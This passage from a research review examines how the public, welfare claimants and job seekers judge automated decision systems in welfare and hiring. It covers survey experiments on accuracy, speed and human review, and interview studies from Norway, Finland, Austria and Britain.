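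The size of any effect in a conjoint experiment depends on the range of values the researchers choose. Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% cuts wrong decisions from 20 in 100 to one. Raising it from 80% to 90% had an effect of 8 points for visas, about the same as the right to appeal. Had Horvath and colleagues compared only 88% with 90%, accuracy would probably have looked trivial. But halving the mistakes, by going from 80% to 90%, had twice the effect of giving officials most of the decision, so accuracy would still have mattered more than human involvement if the range had stopped at 90%.

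The way people answered does not seem to explain the difference. Germans gave ratings, while Britons had to choose, which might push people towards concrete numbers such as prices. But British respondents also rated the fairness of each system, and human involvement had an even smaller effect on those ratings. The subject of the decision may matter more. Most Britons will never apply for a visa to work in Britain, and a parking permit matters less than months of support or a cut in benefits. An experiment on employment offices that varied both accuracy and human review could settle the question.

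### What the system is for

People rate the same technology differently depending on where it is used, as the German experiment found for hiring and the employment agency. Arnesen and colleagues compared three public decisions in Norway: whom to place in a welfare-to-work programme, where to settle refugees and which prisoners to release on parole. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found more support for AI in the first two than in parole. Arnesen explains that Norwegian officials decide manually where to settle refugees, using data about each person, and that case managers also assess parole. Norway does not use AI for parole decisions, but other countries use programs that predict reoffending, and these programs have caused controversy.

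*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a deliberative poll in which 207 residents of Norway learned about and discussed the use of AI in public-sector cases, answering the same questions before and after. Overall, participants became more supportive of using AI in these cases once they knew more about them. A control group helped separate the effect of the event from changes that would have happened anyway, which makes this a stronger test than comparing informed and uninformed people in an ordinary survey. But the result depends on what the organisers taught, and a course that focused on the Austrian formula might have reduced support. The sample is also too small to say much about differences between groups.

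To explain such differences, Eriksson and colleagues asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI, with each person rating 12 of them from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". Before rating a use, respondents ticked whether it was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or a way of reducing accountability. Together these five qualities predicted very accurately which uses people found acceptable on average. People who have just ticked "risky" may choose a rating that is consistent with that answer, so the researchers recalculated each use's qualities with its supporters and opponents counted equally. The qualities still predicted acceptability.

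This may explain the Norwegian result. The risk of releasing a prisoner who then commits a crime is obvious, and someone has to answer for it. With training programmes, the benefit of getting a place is easier to see than the harm of being passed over. It would be interesting to apply the same method to fraud risk scoring, because respondents thinking of taxpayers might tick "benefit" while those thinking of honest claimants might tick "risk".

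### Trust, importance and performance

Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector*, found that people barely cared whether a system works, although they should care a great deal if they weigh benefits and risks. They surveyed 2,661 Germans from an online panel, before October 2021, about one of two real applications. One predicts where burglaries will happen so that the police can patrol there, and the other predicts a patient's risk of skin cancer so that doctors can screen more closely.

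Half of the respondents, chosen at random, saw several examples of predictive policing or skin cancer algorithms that detected only 5% to 15% of the burglaries or cancers that occurred. The other half saw examples that detected 85% to 95%. Everyone then answered four questions about their support for algorithms in that field, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1. Average support for predictive policing was 0.60 among those who saw the poor algorithms and 0.63 among those who saw the good ones. For skin cancer, the averages were 0.64 and 0.66.

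People's attitudes were associated with larger differences in support. The predicted gap between people who attached the least and the most importance to security or health was 0.17 to 0.19. For trust in the institutions that would use the algorithm, the gap was 0.11 to 0.17. People who felt uneasy about technology were the least supportive, with a gap of 0.40 to 0.61. Wenzelburger and colleagues conclude that citizens judge an algorithm by things they already know, such as whether they trust the police, because they have nothing to compare a detection rate with.

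The comparison needs care because the survey randomly varied only performance. People who trust the police differ from people who do not in many other ways, so the survey cannot show that more trust would cause more support. The gaps for trust and importance also compare opposite ends of the scale, where there are few people. In the policing group, a respondent with fairly high trust (one standard deviation above the average) would score only about 0.025 higher than an average respondent. Replacing a nearly useless algorithm with a nearly perfect one raised scores by roughly the same amount, so trust did not matter much more than performance in ordinary cases. The surprising result is the small effect of such a large difference in performance.

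The way the question was asked may be part of the explanation. Respondents saw examples of algorithms but then gave their opinion on algorithms in policing or medicine as a whole, and a person can dislike a bad example without rejecting such algorithms in general. Many also spent too little time on the introduction to take it in. In the British experiment, where accuracy mattered a great deal, respondents saw two systems side by side and could easily tell that 99% was better than 80%. A citizen who reads that the employment office has introduced profiling sees only one system, usually without any accuracy figure, so the German result is probably the better guide in that situation.

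In the three-country survey by Kaun and colleagues, Germans who trusted public institutions more were less positive about automated sorting of job seekers. Wenzelburger and colleagues found the opposite for policing and medicine.

### The case that acceptance is reasoned approval

Many people who accept automated decisions may do so because they have thought about it and concluded that the software is better than the official, not because they are uninformed or resigned. Officials make mistakes, get tired and have prejudices, and two caseworkers can reach different decisions about the same application. A program applies the same rule to everyone, and a court or a researcher can test that rule on thousands of cases, which nobody can do with an adviser's intuition. The Austrian formula became a scandal partly because people could read the deduction for women in a table, whereas an adviser who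 quietly expected less of women would have left no such record.

In *Who is the fairest of them all?* (Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese, 2020), most of the 958 Dutch adults surveyed expected AI to decide more fairly than humans. Their reasons included the influence of emotions on human decisions and the belief that AI relies on data and calculation. Similarly, some Swedes expected computers to be more impartial about income support, and some Britons expected less discrimination from AI than from welfare officers. Wenzelburger and colleagues cite research in which people who had experienced discrimination preferred algorithmic decisions because they expected them to be fairer.

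Approval of this kind can persist even when the decision is unfavourable. *For Me or Against Me?*, which describes six experiments on decisions in organisations, found that people thought an unfavourable decision fairer when it came from an AI than when it came from a human, and reacted less negatively for that reason. They saw the AI as unemotional. This is compatible with the RAND finding that people were slightly more willing to take an algorithm to court, because the RAND respondents faced decisions with something wrong with them, and an unfavourable decision can still be correct. People may accept a refusal from a machine more calmly as long as they believe the machine is right.

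The British conjoint experiment also supports the idea that people judge public services by their results. Respondents wanted systems that were accurate, cheap and open to appeal, and they showed no blanket preference for human officials.

This approval rests on a vulnerable belief. In *For Me or Against Me?*, the AI's advantage shrank when the researchers drew attention to bias in AI. This does not make the approval irrational, since reasoned approval should change with the facts, but it does mean that much of the approval recorded in surveys depends on people not having heard about the system's errors. Performance had only a tiny effect in the study by Wenzelburger and colleagues, so some supporters might not change their minds even if they did hear about them. Supporters who would be equally happy with an algorithm that misses nine burglaries in ten have a favourable attitude to the police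 or to technology, which can hardly be called a judgement about the algorithm.

### What invented cases leave out

Vignettes give respondents facts that people lack in real life. Horvath and colleagues could tell respondents that 99% of decisions were correct, but an applicant for income support has no such figure. The agency may not have it either, because wrongful refusals that are never appealed are not counted as mistakes. People do prefer accurate systems, but this preference can influence their opinion of actual systems only if someone measures and publishes how accurate those systems are.

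Respondents also have to take the human in the loop at face value. When told that an employee makes the final decision, they may imagine someone who reads the file carefully and disagrees with the program when necessary. Polish counsellors, however, hardly ever overruled their software. Arni and Körtner (2026) describe a field experiment in public employment agencies where caseworkers did respond to predictions of how long each job seeker would be unemployed. The aim was to get caseworkers to do more for people at risk of long-term unemployment, but they instead did more for people with a short predicted spell, who then left unemployment even faster. The caseworkers kept the final say, as in the version that Germans rated as fair. Few respondents can have had this outcome in mind, and nobody asked them whether they would still call this arrangement fair.

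Another limit is that the German and British experiments date from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and concern about AI in welfare has risen in Britain since then. People's ranking of features may have changed less than their overall level of support, but only a repeat of the experiments could confirm that.

Finally, these designs cannot distinguish approval from resignation. All of the systems that Horvath and colleagues offered contained AI, so even respondents who wanted none of them counted as accepting one. Kern and colleagues let people reject every version, but people's ratings of fairness and acceptability were very closely correlated (0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Some people may have given the same answer twice to save effort, or the two judgements may rarely differ when nothing is at stake. Someone who needs next month's payment can go along with a system they think is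 unfair, but someone judging an invented case has no reason to make that compromise.

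## Do people who are not subject to a system judge it differently?

Most of the respondents discussed so far were judging software that would make decisions about other people. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) examines whether this matters by putting the same question to welfare claimants and non-claimants. It reports three online studies with 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, which are also the basis of the Max Planck Society's article on benefit recipients. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide on benefit applications, and non-claimants did not expect this. The differences are small, however, and one of the three studies complicates the usual explanation for them.

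### How many mistakes is a faster answer worth?

Agencies often present speed as the main advantage of automation. Australia's benefits agency, for example, reported that it had processed 1.3 million unemployment benefit claims in 55 days, work that normally took two and a half years. Dong and colleagues wanted to know how many extra false rejections people would accept for such gains in speed.

In February 2022, researchers asked 987 Americans to imagine that a public servant would take eight weeks to handle a benefit application. An AI program could do it one to six weeks faster but would make 5% to 30% more false rejections. Each person rated all 36 combinations of six speeds and six error levels in random order, on a scale from 0 ("definitely a public servant") to 100 ("definitely the AI program"), with 50 meaning no preference. The sample matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity,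 and 20% said they were receiving a welfare benefit.

The British study followed in September 2022, with 1,462 people, just under half of whom were receiving Universal Credit. Participants imagined applying for that benefit. This time the wait for a decision by a public servant was four weeks. The program shortened the wait by zero to three weeks and made between 0% and 20% more false rejections, which gave 20 versions of the scenario.

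Ratings rose with each week saved and fell with each extra percentage point of false rejections. The ratio of the two effects implies that saving one week offset 2.4 extra percentage points of false rejections in the US and 5 in the UK. If everyone got an answer a week sooner, ratings would therefore stay the same even if 24 more of every 1,000 applicants entitled to a benefit were refused it in the US, or 50 more in the UK.

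Britons accepted about twice as many extra false rejections as Americans for each week saved, but they were not necessarily more tolerant of mistakes. A week was a quarter of the four-week wait in the British study and an eighth of the eight-week wait in the American one. For each 1% cut in the waiting time, Americans accepted 0.19 percentage points of extra false rejections and Britons 0.20. People may have been reacting to the proportion of the wait that the program saved, although the two studies also differed in country, benefit and range of error rates. A ministry that applied the British figure of five points per week to a benefit with a six-month backlog could badly misjudge how many extra false rejections people would accept.

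An exchange rate also shows only which programs people like equally well, not whether they want any of them. In one of the 20 British versions, the program was exactly as fast and as accurate as a public servant. Its average rating was 45.4, and a rating below 50 means that people leaned towards the human. By the British exchange rate, a program that is one week faster but has an error rate five points higher should get about the same rating, so the average Briton in the study would still prefer the public servant. Dong and colleagues write that the public tolerates modest losses of accuracy for faster decisions, but this describes how people compare programs with each other.

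### The gap between claimants and non-claimants

About half of the participants in each study answered from their own position. Among them, claimants' ratings were on average 5.9 points lower than non-claimants' in the US and 5.7 points lower in the UK. Claimants rated all 36 American and 20 British versions lower, but the gap ranged from 0.3 to 12.8 points in the US and from 0.1 to 8.7 in the UK. The widest American gap was for programs that were only a little faster and a little less accurate. Perhaps nearly everyone prefers a public servant to a program that makes many mistakes, so there is more room for disagreement when the program is almost as good.

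An overall average can hide this gap almost completely. Suppose non-claimants give a program an average rating of 50 and claimants rate it 5.9 points lower, at 44.1. If 20% of respondents are claimants, the average for the whole sample is 48.8, which is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' rating and 4.7 points above the claimants' rating. A government that designs its system to suit the average respondent will come close to what most people want, but its error will be four times as large for the people who use the system.

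The problem is worse for benefits that fewer people receive. If only 5% of the sample are claimants, the average is 49.7, and claimants are 5.6 points below it. The British study avoided this by recruiting roughly equal numbers from both groups, but the typical opinion poll does not.

A gap of under six points on a 100-point scale is still small compared with the differences within each group. When the program performed exactly as well as a public servant, the standard deviation of the British ratings was 28.7 points, five times the gap. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen claimant will be more sceptical than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56 times out of 100. Both groups include many people who would be happy to let the program decide and many who would not.

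### What each group expected of the other

Among the other participants, non-claimants rated the programs as if they were claimants, and claimants rated them as if they were taxpayers who received no benefit. The researchers then compared these ratings with the other group's actual answers.

In the US, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8. In the UK, the researchers paid participants £1.60, plus 3p for each of their 20 guesses that fell within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness, by 4.2 points. British claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

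These errors are easier to interpret as the gap each group expected. We calculated the figures in the last two rows from the published averages.

| Points by which non-claimants are more favourable to AI | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Actual gap | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Gap that non-claimants expected | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gap that claimants expected | 1.1 | 4.8 |

American non-claimants expected almost no gap between claimants' views and their own, and British non-claimants were only slightly better at predicting it. Psychologists call this tendency to assume that other people share one's opinion "false consensus", and Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) used the term in the title of the paper's first version, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*.

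American claimants also expected hardly any difference, so the claim that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them depends mostly on the British study. In the American study, the likely range for the claimants' error (0.5 to 9.2 points) includes the whole range for the non-claimants' error (4.4 to 8.4). The researchers call the American asymmetry small. Only about 95 claimants made guesses in that study, which is one reason the researchers recruited equal groups in Britain.

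Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that British non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew someone who was claiming, or thought they were likely to claim in the near future. Only about 370 non-claimants were making guesses, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but there was no sign of a large one.

Dong and colleagues relate the asymmetry to laboratory studies in which people with more power were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. They also mention the sociological theory that marginalised groups have more reason to learn how the majority thinks. Non-claimants who used to claim apparently had no advantage, which counts against the simpler explanation that most claimants once lived without benefits and remember what they thought then. Whatever the reason, a well-meaning official who tries to imagine what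 claimants want may well get it wrong, which matters for how governments consult the public.

### Do claimants mind mistakes more?

The third study, from December 2024, does not support the explanation that the gap exists because claimants, who would lose their income, are more afraid of false rejections. Dong and colleagues recruited 800 Americans, half of them claimants, for a conjoint experiment in which each person chose between two AI programs 30 times. Respondents read that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of applications. Each program cut the waiting time by 0% to 50% and raised the chance of a false rejection by 0% to 50%.

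These percentages are relative to the human figures, so a "10% higher chance" of false rejection means 33% instead of 30%. Respondents also saw the resulting figures. The table gives some of the effects, in percentage points, on the probability that people chose a program, compared with one that performed like a public servant.

| Change in the program | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 36 days' wait instead of 40 | +1 | +6 |
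| 28 days instead of 40 | +7 | +12 |
| 20 days instead of 40 | +11 | +19 |
| 33% false rejections instead of 30% | −12 | −11 |
| 39% instead of 30% | −35 | −39 |
| 45% instead of 30% | −58 | −64 |

Claimants and non-claimants both cared much more about accuracy than about speed. The two groups did not clearly differ on small losses of accuracy, but non-claimants penalised large losses slightly more. Over all levels, claimants gave accuracy about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, and gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

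This result is puzzling because applicants benefit most from a quick decision. Perhaps people who already receive a benefit care less about the wait because theirs is over, but the researchers did not ask them. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants fail to recognise. Help from a caseworker may be one of them. One man interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) had a caseworker who actively helped him improve his chances of getting benefits, which waiting times and error rates do not measure.

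Every option in the third study was an AI program, so the study could not repeat the test that produced the gap of nearly six points, which was whether claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants to give up the public servant. The results still make it less likely that the gap came mainly from worry about mistakes, because claimants should then have penalized inaccurate programs more than non-claimants did, and they did not. Claimants' resistance may have more to do with losing the public servant, or with being unimpressed by the time saved.

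Respondents in this study also seemed less willing to accept errors than those in the earlier ones. They accepted a 0.2% higher chance of false rejection for each 1% cut in waiting time. Cutting one working week from a 40-day wait is a 12.5% reduction, for which they would accept a 2.5% higher chance. That would raise a 30% rejection rate to about 30.8%, an increase of less than one percentage point, compared with 2.4 points in the first American study. Seeing two programs side by side, with the waiting times and rejection rates spelled out, may have drawn more attention to mistakes.

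Both groups had trouble predicting what the other would choose. Claimants underestimated how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants by 8.0 points, and non-claimants overestimated how much it mattered to claimants by 4.9. Non-claimants also overestimated how much speed mattered to claimants, by 8.2 points. The claimants' error on speed was 1.8 points and fell just short of statistical significance. It might have been chance, but each test compares averages for just five levels, so claimants may have misjudged speed a little too. The asymmetry therefore appears only for speed in this study, and on accuracy claimants were further off than non-claimants.

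### Disliking the program and losing trust in the government

In the British study, participants also said whether their trust in the government would fall or rise if it replaced public servants with each of the 20 programs. The less people wanted a program to handle applications, the more trust they expected to lose. The correlation was 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Expected trust was more strongly correlated with a program's accuracy (0.41 for claimants and 0.42 for non-claimants) than with its speed (0.21 and 0.25).

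Even people who do not claim Universal Credit expected that they would think less of a government that used bad software to run it. This gives ministers a reason to care about the accuracy of software that most voters will never encounter. The finding fits research cited by Dong and colleagues, in which people who lost trust in one agency's AI also lost trust in AI at other agencies.

The correlations probably exaggerate the connection. Participants answered the two questions one after the other, 20 times, on similar scales, and someone in a hurry could have given roughly the same answer to both. People are also not very good at predicting how they will feel about a government later, especially since other news will influence them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how trust actually changes. The survey by Wenzelburger and colleagues found that people who trusted an institution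 were more supportive of its algorithms, so trust could also influence opinions about software.

### How solid is the claimant gap?

The best reason to take the gap seriously is that it is consistent. It was almost the same size in two countries with different benefits, waiting times and error rates, and claimants were more sceptical about every program in both studies. But all three studies recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Claimants who do paid online surveys are probably more comfortable with computers than claimants who have no internet access or struggle with forms. If so, the real gap could be wider than the studies found. Matching the American sample to the population in age, sex and ethnicity does not correct for this.

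Participants also reported their own claimant status. In Britain, the researchers asked about Universal Credit twice, once through Prolific and once in the survey, and excluded anyone whose answers differed. The American studies used the broader category of welfare benefits, which can include both someone who works full-time and receives help with groceries and someone who depends entirely on a disability payment. These people may have little in common, and grouping them together would tend to blur any differences between claimants and everyone else.

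A difference in wording also weakens the comparison. Claimants answering for themselves read "You are applying for a social benefit", while non-claimants read that "someone else in your city" was applying. People may be more careful about their own application than about a stranger's. Non-claimants who put themselves in a claimant's place to make their guesses read the version about their own application, which allows a rough check. In the US, their ratings were only 0.5 points higher than those of non-claimants judging a stranger's application, and in the UK they were 1.5 points lower. The wording can therefore explain little of a gap of almost six points, although imagining that one is applying for a benefit is not the same as needing one.

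The researchers registered three predictions before the British study. They correctly predicted that non-claimants would be bad at guessing claimants' preferences. They also expected to find distinct types of people who weighed speed and accuracy differently, but found no clear set of types in the data. Finally, they expected one week of waiting to matter less than five percentage points of accuracy, but the two mattered about equally. The choice to compare a week with five points was arbitrary, so this last failure has limited importance, but it does show that even specialists could not reliably predict how people would make the trade-off. The first American study had no registered predictions, and the 2024 version of the paper describes all of its analyses as exploratory.

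Nobody in the experiments stood to lose money, whichever program they preferred. None of the programs in the first two studies was more accurate than a public servant, so the gap reflects how claimants react to software that is no more accurate than officials. Real software might sometimes make fewer mistakes, and Dong and colleagues stress that human decisions are not free of error or discrimination either. The gap might shrink or disappear for a program that rejected fewer people by mistake.

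### Other comparisons of affected and unaffected people

The British survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute avoids some of these problems because it recruited people at random and interviewed some by phone. It did not record who was claiming benefits, but it compared people by income. Overall, 63% of the public were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. The figure was 68% among people with a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size, and 69% among people with few digital skills. These gaps of five or six percentage points are modest, like the claimant gap, though the two scales are not directly comparable.

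Among people on low incomes, 42% were concerned about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, compared with 47% of the public. This suggests that a general fear of AI does not fully explain their discomfort with automated decisions. However, they may be less concerned about chatbots because they use them less and have less reason to think about their drawbacks.

In the three-country survey, older people supported job-seeker sorting more than younger people did. This also fits the idea that distance from a system makes people more accepting of it, but it is weak evidence because the two groups differ in many other ways.

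The most recent study of people judging a system that might be used on them concerns private employers. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, recruited 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Each compared eight pairs of hiring systems and was asked, "Which system would you prefer to be evaluated by?" The systems varied in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, whether they had an independent check for bias, and whether applicants could get an explanation, ask for a human from the start or appeal.

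Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system when a human made the final decision and AI only made suggestions or screened applicants first. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the probability by 28.5 points, a statistically indistinguishable effect. A right to appeal added 16 points, an explanation 13, the option of a human from the start 13, and a bias check 7.

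The British permit experiment by Horvath and colleagues gave a very different result, with accuracy counting for far more than human involvement. This may not mean that people want a human much more when the decision is about them, because the studies differed in other ways. The American job seekers saw a plain choice between "AI decides alone" and a human decision, whereas the Britons saw human involvement as a percentage of the decision. The studies also took place years apart, in different countries, and on different subjects. Wang and colleagues surveyed only people looking for work, so their results cannot show how much of the difference comes from being affected.

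Their experiment does help explain what claimants might value besides speed and accuracy. Job seekers valued an appeal about as much when a system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified people as when it rejected 30%. The difference was less than five percentage points, which Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count as negligible. The same was true of the bias check and the option of a human from the start. If job seekers wanted these rights only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes. They seem to value them partly for their own sake, so making a system more accurate would not fully compensate for taking them away.

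The British welfare study seems to conflict with this, since telling people about the right to appeal had no detectable effect, but its design may explain the difference. The job seekers could compare a system that allowed appeals with one that did not, while each British participant read about the same appeal arrangement in all 20 versions and so had nothing to compare it with.

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison between claimants and non-claimants. In September 2025, the Max Planck Society announced that a follow-up was under way in Denmark to reach vulnerable people and ask about a wider range of public decisions. It uses the infrastructure of Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office. With official records, researchers could confirm who receives a benefit and more easily find claimants who never sign up for online surveys.

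## What reasons do people give in interviews?

Surveys can record whether someone finds an automated decision system acceptable, but seldom why. An interviewer can ask, and may find that the person's answer is really about the government or a bad experience with an official. But interview studies rarely use random samples, and they are small enough that "most participants" may mean a dozen people. They can show that some people have a certain reason and how it fits with their other opinions, but not how many people in a country share it.

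### Trusting whoever runs the system

In 2022, Schmager, Grøder and colleagues showed 20 people in Norway a prototype of a welfare agency's website (*Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, 2024). The agency was developing a model to predict how long a person's sick leave would last, so that case handlers could concentrate on people who needed them and skip unnecessary meetings. The website explained the prediction's purpose, the personal data it used and the case handler's role, then asked for consent, which people could refuse without giving a reason or suffering any consequences. The participants, chosen to resemble Norwegians on sick leave in age, gender and education, thought aloud as they clicked through it.

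Nineteen of the 20 participants agreed. Several said this was because they trusted the government, and some had not read the explanations they were agreeing to. "I don't have time to read all this, but I trust the government," one said. Others called themselves naive for trusting it so much. One participant said they would have been more careful with a telecoms company, because it might sell the data. Some reasons were more practical. A participant who had radiotherapy while on sick leave thought the compulsory meetings about returning to work had been a waste of money, and hoped the tool would prevent them.

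Their trust had limits. Some were surprised by how much data the government held about them, and wondered whether their employer would see it. Before using the prototype, participants rated how comfortable they were with AI in public services, and afterwards they rated how comfortable they were with "such a tool". About 40% gave a higher rating the second time and 20% a lower one. This does not show that the explanations made people more comfortable, because the second question was about one fairly harmless tool and the first was about AI in public services generally. The researchers had also developed the prototype with the agency, which may have made some participants reluctant to criticise it.

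In *Trust-Affording Action*, Rannisto and Vainionpää (2025) found similar reasoning among 15 Finns whom they and their colleagues interviewed in four rounds between 2020 and 2023. In the first two rounds, ten people also kept diaries, first about Finland's Covid-19 contact-tracing app and then about other services that used AI. The third round was about a bank, and only the fourth was about benefits. In that round, five people who had used the services of Kela, the agency that pays Finland's basic benefits, discussed a hypothetical use of AI in social assistance.

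These participants often judged the AI by who owned it. A 34-year-old animal care worker thought Kela's AI should be trustworthy in principle because Kela belongs to the state. An electrician who was often sceptical about AI still expected the state to handle information more precisely than companies. This fits the link between trust and support that Wenzelburger and colleagues found in Germany.

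Often, though, the Finns struggled to give examples of AI in their own lives or to say whether they trusted it. Rannisto and Vainionpää call this "quiet" trust, meaning habitual trust that lasts until something disturbs it. A retired teacher said that when things go well, there is no need to think about them. One mother stopped trusting the game Pokémon Go when its camera seemed to focus on her home instead of the cartoon creature, and she then told her child to take the pictures against a white wall. Someone with quiet trust in a benefits agency might tell a survey that its software is acceptable, but this would be closer to indifference than to approval. Rannisto works part-time for the consultancy that helped build the tracing app, although he was not involved in that project.

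Other Finns who relied on Kela had much less confidence in it. Kela automates routine tasks and decisions that leave no room for dispute. In *Experiencing Social Exclusion and Distrust*, Palukka, Koski and colleagues (2025) held seven two-hour group discussions with 35 people in autumn 2023 and spring 2024. They recruited participants through a centre that trains people who have had mental health or substance use problems to support others. All were unemployed or on a disability pension, and all had claimed benefits because they could not cover their basic expenses.

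Many of these claimants felt that officials suspected them. One thought the employment service was "fishing for information" because it believed they were cheating. Another withdrew cash before going out for a hamburger, to keep the meal off the bank statements that Kela requires. A third, who was unemployed and also unfit for work, could not find anyone at Kela who knew how to handle both. The claimants also disliked having people they never met decide their cases online.

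Most of these complaints are about online forms, bank statements and remote officials, and an agency without any algorithms could cause all of them. Palukka and colleagues were also looking for burdens, so they had less reason to report what worked well. The discussions are therefore weak evidence of what claimants think about automated decisions themselves. But if people judge software by its owner, as the other Finns did, claimants who feel that an agency suspects them will probably expect the same from its software. This could help explain why claimants in the experiments by Dong and colleagues were more sceptical of AI than non-claimants, although nobody has tested it.

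### Why people want a human to decide

In the survey experiments, people preferred an official to make the final decision, at least when they knew nothing about error rates or appeals. The Norwegian interviewees wanted a case handler more as someone to argue with than as someone to check the calculation. One said that if a prediction is wrong, you can explain this to a person but not to an AI. Another asked, "Where should I complain to?"

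Two participants preferred to leave humans out so that decisions would be more impartial. One suspected that people who push and beg may get more, and thought it fairer to rely on the AI than on whether an applicant was "yelling or crying". Quiet people with serious problems might lose out under a sympathetic official, a risk that people who argue for human discretion usually overlook.

British job seekers were similarly divided about hiring software. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025) describes four online focus groups with 33 people who had recently applied for jobs. The research agency ran them for the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The sample leaned towards people from poorer backgrounds and groups that biased software might harm, and one focus group consisted mainly of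 people with negative views of automation. The discussions covered hiring by private and public employers, not decisions by employment offices about whom to help.

The moderators described four levels of automation, from a simple filter to a system that makes the hiring decision alone. Most participants were comfortable with a filter that checked basic requirements, but all disliked the fully automated system. They said that humans have common sense and can see the strengths of a candidate who meets only five of six criteria. According to Revealing Reality, participants had few other reasons for believing that humans decide better.

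Some people who had been treated badly by employers initially thought that software might be fairer. People who disliked automation could also distrust recruiters. One participant in the group with negative views said that an interviewer's face can drop as soon as they see an applicant's age or sex, whereas a machine would at least be consistent.

Employment office staff have a better idea than the Norwegians or the British job seekers of how carefully a human would check the software. Zenkl (2025), in *The taming of sociodigital anticipations*, interviewed 23 employees of the Austrian employment service, the AMS, between August and October 2023, about three years after the trial of its profiling model had ended. Seventeen worked directly with clients, and six were managers who had done so before. They agreed that a human should make the final decision about jobs and training, but feared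 that time pressure, performance targets and a gradual loss of expertise would eventually lead counsellors to follow the computer without questioning it. One predicted that people would rely on the system and "take the convenient route".

The people who are supposed to catch the mistakes expect to become worse at it, which weakens the grounds for the reassurance that the Norwegians felt. Polish counsellors hardly ever changed their software's categories, which suggests that the worry is realistic. The Austrian staff also had a personal interest in human oversight. Zenkl notes that they used it as an argument against being replaced.

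### Thinking that it only affects other people

The experiments by Dong and colleagues showed that non-claimants are more willing than claimants to let AI decide on benefits, but not how they justify this. In the British focus groups, participants applying for mid-level and senior jobs gave a rare explanation of why automation is acceptable for others. They thought it suited junior jobs, where an employer might receive 100 or 200 applications. One argued that it would hardly matter if the software rejected a few of the best candidates, because ten people who could do the job would still be left.

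This is a sensible argument from the employer's point of view. Rejected candidates would see it differently, and the speaker did not apply it to senior jobs, where the consequences of a bad choice seemed too serious. A taxpayer could make the same argument about benefits, accepting some wrong refusals because the system works on the whole. But a welfare agency still owes money to everyone it wrongly refused, while a company with ten suitable applicants can fill its vacancy.

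However, not all the participants applying for entry-level jobs resented this. They generally thought a basic filter, the mildest form of what the professionals recommended for them, was fair and efficient.

Neither Schmager and colleagues nor Palukka and colleagues quote anyone who said that automation did not concern them. Participants had little opportunity to say so, because the Norwegians had to decide whether the agency could use their own data and the Finnish claimants already depended on Kela.

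People may also be unconcerned because they have never heard of a system that affects them. For his master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Do Algorithms dream of fair decisions*, Saxinger (2024) tried to learn how job seekers understood the AMS profiling model, but he managed to interview only two. They told him that other job seekers knew little or nothing about the system, or that talking about it would be a strain for some of them, so he stopped looking for more. His other five interviewees belonged to organisations, two concerned with data rights and three with labour policy, and some worked closely with unemployed people.

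Some job seekers did care a great deal about the system. While it was on trial, they asked their caseworkers to show them the computer's result. A few caseworkers agreed, but the job seekers saw only a number. Other job seekers took rumours about the system to advice organisations, which then began to look into it.

Even so, one of the campaigners was disappointed by the size of the protest. A petition against the algorithm had about 4,000 signatures at the time, although roughly a million people in Austria experience unemployment every year. The interviewee called this "astoundingly little". People who did not sign may have approved of the system, not heard of the petition, not cared, or doubted that signing would help. Seven interviews cannot show which of these was most common, so it would be a guess to say that the wider public accepted the system.

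### Having no choice

In seven of the ten extracts that Palukka and colleagues print from the Finnish claimants' discussions, the speaker describes something they had to do. One had to travel five kilometres to a library because they had no computer or internet connection. Another had to reapply for social assistance every month and worried each time about the result. The proportion means little, since the researchers selected the extracts to illustrate burdens, but the extracts show that people meant they had to use the system because they needed the money.

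A claimant may have to submit a monthly application and still be certain that a new government could abolish it. None of the claimants quoted said that automation itself was unstoppable. A survey question only about whether they had "a choice" would not separate having to use a system from believing that nobody can stop it, and could make claimants appear more fatalistic than they are.

People without a choice often adapt in ways that the agency cannot see, so a count of objections would include very few of them. The claimant who paid for a hamburger in cash expected to do so again, which would leave Kela with an ordinary bank statement and no complaint. British job seekers filled their CVs with words they thought the software searched for, or sent off as many quick online applications as possible.

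The job seekers wanted employers to tell them about automation before they applied, so they could decide whether to continue. Many admitted that they probably would not look for this information and did not read employers' privacy policies now. Still, the same notice would give less choice to people who need last-resort income support, because they have no other agency to turn to, while an applicant who dislikes one company's software can try another company.

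Participants in the Norwegian study had a real alternative, at least within the exercise, and 19 out of 20 still said yes. This is the best evidence in these studies for acceptance that does not come from a lack of options. One participant saw no disadvantages as long as they could still ask for a meeting. But the prediction in this study might save participants an appointment, and it would be risky to assume that as many would agree to a score that could stop their payments.

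### Expecting it to come anyway

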